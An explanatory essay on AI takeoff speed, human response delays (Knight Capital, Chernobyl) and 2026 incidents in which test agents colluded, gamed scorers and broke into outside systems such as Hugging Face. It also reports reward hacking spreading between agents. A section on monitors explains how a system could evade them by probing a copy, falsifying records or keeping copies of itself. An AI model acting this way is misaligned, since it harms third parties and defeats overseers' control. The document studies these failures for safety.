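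Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, tried to estimate the returns to AI research in a 2025 paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They measured returns by *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Their central estimate was 1.2, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, φ = 2 − 1/*r*. The central estimate then gives a φ of about 1.17, so each doubling would take about 11% less time than the last. The range for φ runs from −0.5 to 1.7, which is compatible both with progress that quickly becomes very slow and with an explosion. Davidson and Houlden thought that fully automating AI research would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, and put the chance of more than ten at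 about 20%.

The main objection is that AI research also needs experiments, which need chips. If a company had ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips, each researcher would have a tenth of the computing power. If progress therefore rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, Davidson and Houlden's central figure would give a φ of about 0.67 instead of 1.17, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

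Data from AI companies have not settled how serious this bottleneck is. In a 2025 paper, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu analysed four AI companies' spending on researchers and computing between 2014 and 2024. One version of their analysis implied that companies could easily make up for scarce computing with more research labour. Another, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, implied that they could hardly do so. The square root in the example may be too pessimistic, because better researchers would presumably choose their experiments more carefully and AI companies are buying chips as fast as they can. But φ starts so close to 1 that even a mild bottleneck would bring it below 1.

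### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and defined a model's *time horizon* as the time these people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with an eight-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person a working day, however long the model itself takes.

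The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 110 days. By Greenblatt's figures, the doubling time had historically been about 210 days, and fell to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Early in 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, as developers ran out of room to expand a newer training method, but it hadn't slowed by November.

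The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for models than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Today's best models have horizons well beyond 30 minutes, so this easier range can't explain why their recent progress has been so fast.

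Whether progress looks like a jump depends partly on what is measured. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that there is no scale of AI ability on which each point always means the same amount of improvement, so nobody can say objectively whether a new model is a leap or a small step. Whether the atomic bomb was a jump also depends on the measure. In 1945 the energy a bomb released per kilogram rose thousands of times in a single step, but the attack on Hiroshima killed roughly as many people as the firebombing of Tokyo had five months earlier. The sudden change was that one aircraft could do the work of about three hundred.

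Steady improvement can also make a dangerous ability appear quite suddenly. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps, all of which must work. An AI agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete the attack about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete it about 82% of the time. Testers who measured only single steps would see a modest improvement, even though the agent had gone from usually failing to usually completing the attack.

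Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Judgement has lagged behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor and colleagues point out that most evaluations of recursive self-improvement use checkable tasks and so may miss the abilities AI would need to choose which research to do.

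This weakness is a reason to doubt that AI will soon run its own research, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks. Models are improving fastest on tasks with a clear test of success, and hacking is one of these because a break-in either works or it doesn't.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. METR then examined Anthropic from the inside. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress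 from accelerating further.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The remaining evidence includes a rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes this rise as 1.9 times faster than before, with no decisive evidence about the cause. Anthropic had a reason to hide details that might help its competitors, but the redactions mean that only one company and the evaluators it let in can see some of the most important evidence about a possible takeoff.

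By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was writing most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. Less than two months later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI's contribution may have grown in the meantime, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely for AI that helps human engineers. The October report deserves more weight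 because it includes measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu made his remark in an interview.

OpenAI falls somewhere in between. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but warned that research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with the increase in code and experiments. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models.

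Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such figures discredit the forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He compared horizons (the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time) extrapolated from METR's trend with those in the companies' records of real work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This objection is serious because AI research is real work, which is messier than a benchmark. But if horizons on real work also rose tenfold a year, they would make up a 33-fold gap in about 18 months. Naam doubts that they will rise that fast, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October, but this is only four months of data from one company.

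### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how quickly opinions can change. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly changed. By 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

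METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. The forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4%. They then used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

Their earlier record suggests some caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. They had overestimated the pace in that scenario, then underestimated it in August, and they say they have no firm explanation of why their model went wrong. The new forecast also relies heavily on evidence about a single company, some of it secret. It is good evidence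 that a very fast takeoff is possible, but it doesn't establish that one will happen in 2027.

### What a yearly review would miss

A slow institution can have much the same problem without an explosion. Suppose a company reviews the safety of its AI agents every January and decides which systems they may use and how often a person must check their work. Steady exponential growth between reviews is enough to leave those decisions badly out of date:

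rise between reviews = 2^(months between reviews ÷ doubling time in months)

If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it rises about 3.3-fold in a year (2^(12/7)). If it doubles every 3.6 months, it rises about tenfold (2^(12/3.6)). Agents that could handle an eight-hour task at the first review could handle one of about 26 hours at the next under the slower trend, and one of about 80 hours, or two working weeks, under the faster one. The managers may have allowed the agents into the payment system because the agents were not capable enough to do much harm there. By December the agents would be capable enough, though nobody had made a new decision about their access.

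At the faster pace, the company would have to hold reviews about every six months to see no more than a 3.3-fold rise between them. But testing becomes harder as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The company would need such tests more often, and a manager under pressure to save money might well decide that last year's tests were good enough.

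Outsiders see progress in bigger steps than developers do, because companies release models only occasionally. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model 53 points on its index of AI ability, compared with 30 for Google's previous model above the cheaper Flash class. A customer who used only Google's larger models would have waited more than seven months for a new one and then seen a rise of 23 points at once. Mowshowitz describes the same effect at Anthropic. Progress across its public models can appear steady except for a single jump at Claude Mythos, which the company announced in April 2026. When unreleased models are included, the jump becomes part of a continuous acceleration.

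Legislators are slower still. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 with no specific rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, lawmakers had to add a chapter on such models, and the law came into force in August 2024, 40 months after the proposal. In 40 months, AI's time horizon would rise about fiftyfold if it doubled every seven months, and more than 2,000-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months.

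OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, fears that methods for understanding and monitoring AI may not keep up if AI greatly speeds up its own development, according to *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. Recursive self-improvement would make the problem much worse, but the company in the example is in trouble even without it and without superintelligent agents.

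## Whether fast systems can be stopped in time

A company that reviews its AI agents once a year may have an understanding of their abilities that is months out of date. It can also respond minutes too late to a running agent, because software acts much faster than people can work out what it is doing. Even before capable AI, simple programs did very expensive damage while skilled staff were still trying to understand what was going wrong.

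### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, describes its failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers of its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. In 2005 engineers had moved the counter that the old function relied on to detect when an order was complete, and never tested the function again.

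When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept trading long after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes the router made four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with billions of dollars of unwanted positions and lost over $460 million on them.

Knight had plenty of warning. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees saw the positions piling up as soon as trading began. The account that held them had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router.

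Knight's staff also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old function there too.

### The Flash Crash, 2010

On 6 May 2010, share prices were already falling on bad economic news from Europe when an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the commission that regulates American futures. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

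High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but in a panic it can mean that traders are rapidly passing the same contracts to each other. If volume doubled from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program would double its sales from 1,800 to 3,600, even if the real buyers had left.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. *The Flash Crash*, a later study, quotes the regulators' report that by 2:45:28 p.m. there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second. People need about a quarter of a second just to react to a light. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Most shares regained their losses within about twenty minutes, so the crash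 did much less lasting damage than it might have.

### CrowdStrike, 2024

The faulty CrowdStrike update that grounded flights around the world was available for 78 minutes. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) states that the company released it at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27. A bug in an automatic checker had let the file through. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, but not this kind of update, which it used to respond quickly to new threats.

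Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. That is an average of about 109,000 for each of the 78 minutes the file was available. Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed. Staff had to fix many of them by hand, one at a time, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. The number of working installations took until 29 July, ten days after the update, to return to about 99% of its earlier level, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

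Parametrix, which insures businesses against computer outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses at America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft. This is well above the billion-dollar threshold for large harm, which Knight's loss did not reach. The programs at fault had no goals and no general intelligence. Their mistakes spread mostly because of incompetent management, since a second technician at Knight or a small trial release at CrowdStrike would probably have caught the problem.

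### What a delay costs

When a system does harm at a steady rate, the total depends on how long people take to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it:

harm = rate × (detection time + decision time + action time)

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. Senior staff detected the problem quickly once the market had opened, because they could see the positions growing. Staff then spent nearly all of the 45 minutes working out what to do and trying repairs that failed. If Knight had had a rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards, and had cut off the router after five minutes, it would have lost about $51 million at that average rate.

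An automatic stop would have worked far better. Knight's unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion, at an average of $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed the $2 million limit in less than one second. Stopping the router after one second would have cost about $170,000. These figures assume a constant rate, which is only roughly right because the failed repair made things worse.

Delay matters much more when the harm feeds on itself. If it doubles every *T* minutes, then over a delay of *L* minutes it grows like this:

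harm after the delay = harm at the start × 2^(L/T)

Suppose a malicious program that copies itself has already infected 100 computers:

| Delay before someone stops it | Doubling every 10 minutes | Doubling every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 800 computers | 6,400 |
| 1 hour | 6,400 | 409,600 |
| 2 hours | 409,600 | 1.7 billion |

Halving the delay halves Knight's loss, but it can cut the damage from a self-spreading program by a factor of 64 or more. If the program spreads twice as fast, an organisation must respond twice as fast to keep the damage the same. The last figure in the table is unrealistic because the program would run out of vulnerable computers first, but that can happen quickly. In January 2003, a 376-byte worm called Slammer doubled its infections about every 8.5 seconds in its first minute and reached most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten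 minutes, before any committee could have met.

### Why nuclear reactors give people time to act

In "A Cursed Problem", a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a nuclear reactor. They argue that engineers face an especially hard problem when a process is very fast, amplifies itself, has a narrow margin between useful and disastrous, and is complicated enough to surprise them.

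A nuclear reactor splits uranium nuclei, which release neutrons that split more nuclei. Engineers use *k* for the average number of neutrons from each split that cause another split. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, holds steady at 1 and grows above 1. Nave's *Control Rods for Fission Reactors* gives an example in which *k* is 1.001 and each generation of neutrons lasts a thousandth of a second. Power then doubles in 693 generations, or about 0.7 seconds, which is far too fast for an operator to control.

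People can control reactors because a few neutrons arrive late. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 come from fragments that decay some seconds after the split. If their average delay is 14 seconds, the average generation lasts much longer:

0.9935 × 0.001 s + 0.0065 × 14 s ≈ 0.092 s

The power then takes about 64 seconds to double, which leaves time to move the control rods that absorb neutrons. Doubling stays this slow only while the reaction needs the late neutrons to keep growing. Once *k* passes about 1.0065, the other neutrons are enough on their own. If *k* rose by well under 1%, to 1.0075, power in Nave's example would again double in about 0.7 seconds, leaving the operators almost no time to react.

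Enrico Fermi started the first reactor in 1942 under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares recount that he raised *k* to 1.0006 and let the reaction double every two minutes for 28 minutes. Those fourteen doublings make a 16,384-fold increase, which matches their reported figure of about 16,000. Fermi then shut the reactor down as planned. It had few of the safety measures a modern inspector would demand, and they credit his success to knowing exactly what it would do.

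Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody understands AI nearly as well as physicists understand nuclear reactors. This is a good reason for caution, but it also limits the comparison between the two. Physicists measured the narrow margin between a controlled reaction and a runaway one, but nobody has shown that AI has a similarly sharp threshold. The comparison is easier to accept for speed and self-amplification, since software can already act in milliseconds and copy itself.

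### Chernobyl, 1986

Chernobyl is a useful case here because bad management and fast physics both contributed to the accident, although Transformer's *Book Review* calls the book's pages on reactors and Chernobyl "particularly misplaced". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first accepted a Soviet account that blamed the operators almost entirely, but changed its assessment in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) after learning more about the reactor's design.

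In the Chernobyl reactor, water absorbed neutrons far better than steam did. Under some conditions, more heat therefore made more steam, which sped up the reaction and made more heat. The reactor's second flaw was in its control rods, which had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the lower core and briefly sped up the reaction there. An emergency shutdown could therefore increase the power before reducing it, and the rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in.

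On the night of 25–26 April, the operators were preparing to test the plant's electrical supply. The plan called for 700 megawatts of thermal power, but the power collapsed and they could raise it only to about 200. They changed the plan on the spot and carried on, with nearly all the control rods raised. They probably did not know how little margin they had, because the computer that calculated it took 10 to 15 minutes and had become unreliable.

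An operator at Chernobyl pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40 on 26 April 1986. Alarms for a runaway rise in power came on three seconds later, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the control rods jammed before they reached the bottom. The reactor was destroyed within about seven seconds of the button press. The IAEA thinks inserting the rods was probably a decisive factor, though it isn't certain what started the surge. Around thirty people died within months, and in 2005 a group of United Nations agencies estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed.

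The designers had known about the rods for three years, since engineers at a plant in Lithuania discovered the effect in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but he did not make them. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. The IAEA criticised the operators for improvising, but it also criticised the designers and a regulator too weak to enforce its own rules. Better managers could have prevented the accident years or hours earlier, but even excellent ones could have done nothing in the last seven seconds.

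### Automatic limits

People may not need to react quickly themselves if they install an automatic safeguard that does. The five-second trading pause in the Flash Crash is the best example. CME Group (2010) argued that the pause gave buyers time to return, and urged regulators to require similar pauses elsewhere. The company was praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' report also says prices stabilised when trading resumed. Exchanges still use such pauses. According to Interactive Brokers, several took effect on 9 April 2025, when an announcement about American tariffs sent share prices up sharply.

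A fast response can also make up for a poor understanding of the system. A reader of Understanding AI gives the example of fusion experiments, where the hot gas is too chaotic to predict far ahead, but simple controllers hold it in place by correcting it very quickly. Some safeguards don't need a controller. In TRIGA research reactors, the fuel slows the reaction as it heats up, so operators can deliberately push *k* past the dangerous threshold and the surge ends by itself within a fraction of a second. After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers altered the control rods and added a shutdown system that works in about 2.5 seconds, and other reactors of the same type ran for decades.

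An AI developer could install similar limits on how much an agent spends, how many copies it starts or how many outside computers it contacts in a minute, and cut the agent off if it exceeds them. This would probably work very well against an accident like Knight's.

Automatic limits have weaknesses even against simple faults, since a pause in one place may move the problem elsewhere. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but orders went to other exchanges and the prices kept falling. CME Group notes that more than two minutes after the futures market had paused, one of those shares, the consulting firm Accenture, traded at one cent.

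False alarms are another problem. If a limit wrongly stops each agent once every 1,000 hours, a company with 500 agents will have a false alarm about every two hours. A manager with a deadline may then raise the limit or switch it off. At Chernobyl, operators could bypass some automatic shutdowns by connecting a few wires, and their procedures sometimes allowed it.

### Systems that plan around the limits

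The main objection is that engineers design most automatic limits to catch faults, not deliberate evasion. Knight's router couldn't detect a limit and stay just below it, but people often do. For example, American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, so some criminals deposit $9,000 at a time.

A monitor that misses one harmful action in a thousand will stop a random fault 99.9% of the time. But a system that could test 5,000 different harmful actions on a private copy of the monitor would have more than a 99% chance of finding at least one that gets through, and could then use only that one. A *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong draws the same lesson from computer security, where an attacker with enough time will find the one case in billions that the defender overlooked. If the system had to experiment on the real monitor, its first attempt would almost certainly be caught. Keeping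 the monitor's workings hidden from the system it watches is therefore worth considerable effort.

A limit can still be useful when a system plans around it, because staying below the limit slows the system down. If a company caps each of 1,000 agents at $10,000 a day, the agents can steal at most $10 million a day in total. Weekly audits would limit the loss to about $70 million, compared with about $300 million for monthly audits. Banks similarly look for customers who make many deposits just under $10,000.

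However, a capable system might also lengthen the delays in the formula. It could falsify records so that auditors took longer to notice, give managers a plausible explanation so that they hesitated, and keep copies of itself elsewhere so that switching it off took several attempts. A more capable system would probably be better at all of these, so a safeguard that nobody had weakened could work well for years and then fail against a later model.

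The safest limits hold even if the system understands them perfectly. Cryptographers aim for this by assuming an attacker knows everything about a code except the key. For an AI agent, a spending cap enforced by the bank is better than one in software the agent can edit, and a power switch on a separate circuit is better than a shutdown command the agent has to carry out. People still control the bank account and the switch, so a system that could deceive or bribe them might get past these limits.

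Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, considers a plan to detect a misaligned superintelligence early and turn it off before it escapes. He points out that the plan would itself have to work the first time it was needed. He thinks extra safeguards should make success more likely, but he wouldn't want to rely on them when so much is at stake. After Knight lost $460 million, by contrast, regulators could still investigate and other trading firms could install better limits.

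## What the 2026 incidents at AI developers show

Like Knight Capital in 2012, OpenAI had warnings before its failure in July 2026, but its staff did too little about them. Unlike Knight's router, which only repeated a mistake, OpenAI's agents looked for ways around the company's controls and shared what they found. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computers during tests. These incidents are the best evidence so far of what happens when ordinary companies run highly capable AI, but people draw very different conclusions from them.

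### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, using a test called ExploitGym that has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a specific flaw and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it intended each agent to work alone without the internet.

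METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission on a message board they set up themselves. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

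Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, mainly, according to METR, to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained their flags.

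The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

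### The warnings and the missing monitor

OpenAI published a technical report that dates the company's chances to intervene:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The news did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | An alarm led staff to a test run in which agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
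| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken over a shared internal system | OpenAI repaired the system and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm went off | OpenAI stopped the tests and realised that its agents were responsible |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, more than six weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after staff decided to let the run continue. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI understood what had happened, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

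This was mostly incompetent management. Different people saw parts of the problem, and OpenAI admits that such behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. In July the security team repaired the damaged system, but nobody seems to have asked whether the agents would try again. There is no public evidence that anyone kept the tests going for commercial reasons.

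OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning and flagged misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company says its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The alarm that led to the discovery came eight days after the break-in. OpenAI improved the monitors after learning what they should have caught, so the comparison is somewhat biased in their favour. Still, an older monitor might well have worked, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

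The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of its software, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. They also took control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents in two and a half days, nearly five a minute.

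Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the newest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now requires monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they train or take tests with access to tools. It also began to specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

For the most serious alarms, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new rule requires staff to show that continuing is safe, a test NASA and Thiokol should have applied the night before the *Challenger* launch. OpenAI aims to send the alert within another 30 minutes, so a run could last about an hour after the first sign of trouble. At the rate Hugging Face recorded, that allows about 290 more actions.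 An hour is much better than eight days, but it is still slow compared with software, and OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns.

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's management comes from OpenAI, and no account of the managers is as independent as METR's account of the agents. METR's team, though, had three people and six days on site, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that a company with so much at stake chose its investigators and decided what they could see.

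### Anthropic, Google and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It found a fourth in August, then searched about 481 million records without finding another as serious. All four happened in tests that an outside company, Irregular, had built. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

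In one test the imaginary target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of the real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems ran it in the hour or so before the site removed it. An internal research model broke into a company's system and stopped after identifying the system as real. The fourth case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic reached two of the three organisations it then knew about, and neither had noticed anything.

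In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, arguing that the models had reasonably believed what they were told. In September, it withdrew that account of the models' beliefs and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Mythos 5 had noticed that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

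The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Copies that saw the same evidence without the rest of the task were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The research model also looks less reassuring, because it kept attacking in most of its reruns. Anthropic still regards the configuration error as the immediate cause.

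A configuration error can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, but the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking.

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. Four competitors had made similar disclosures within about two months, so it is hard to blame one unusually careless company or one badly trained model.

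### How cheating spreads between agents

Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack joined after other agents had started it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid gave them programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit honest code, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

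| What the agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agents' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had checked it | 34% |
| In networks of 256: no neighbour cheating | 2% |
| In networks of 256: at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw the rejected cheats went on to cheat. Catching a cheat was not enough to prevent more cheating if other agents could still read it. The pattern behind the 94% figure resembles the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA, although here it took one step instead of years.

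A manager could change some of the influences. When the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated without seeing anyone else do it. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 did. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

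The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages don't predict how agents would behave in other work. The habit didn't always last either, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved to a second problem.

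In a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematics, some agents cheated and others resisted. According to tbreak, a technology site, after one agent found a flaw in the proof checker, fake proofs spread to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other agents checked the fakes, refused to continue and filed complaints without human prompting.

### Careless companies or misaligned models

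One explanation is that ordinary mistakes caused the harm. This is broadly the view of Guerrero-Saade, the security researcher who called the Hugging Face hack negligence. OpenAI let a run continue after an alarm and left its monitors off. Anthropic and Irregular did not check whether their test machines were online. None of the models was a superintelligence, and Anthropic's used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when tested with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic found that filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The danger was also foreseeable. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that researchers had warned in 2025 about groups of agents combining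 in dangerous ways.

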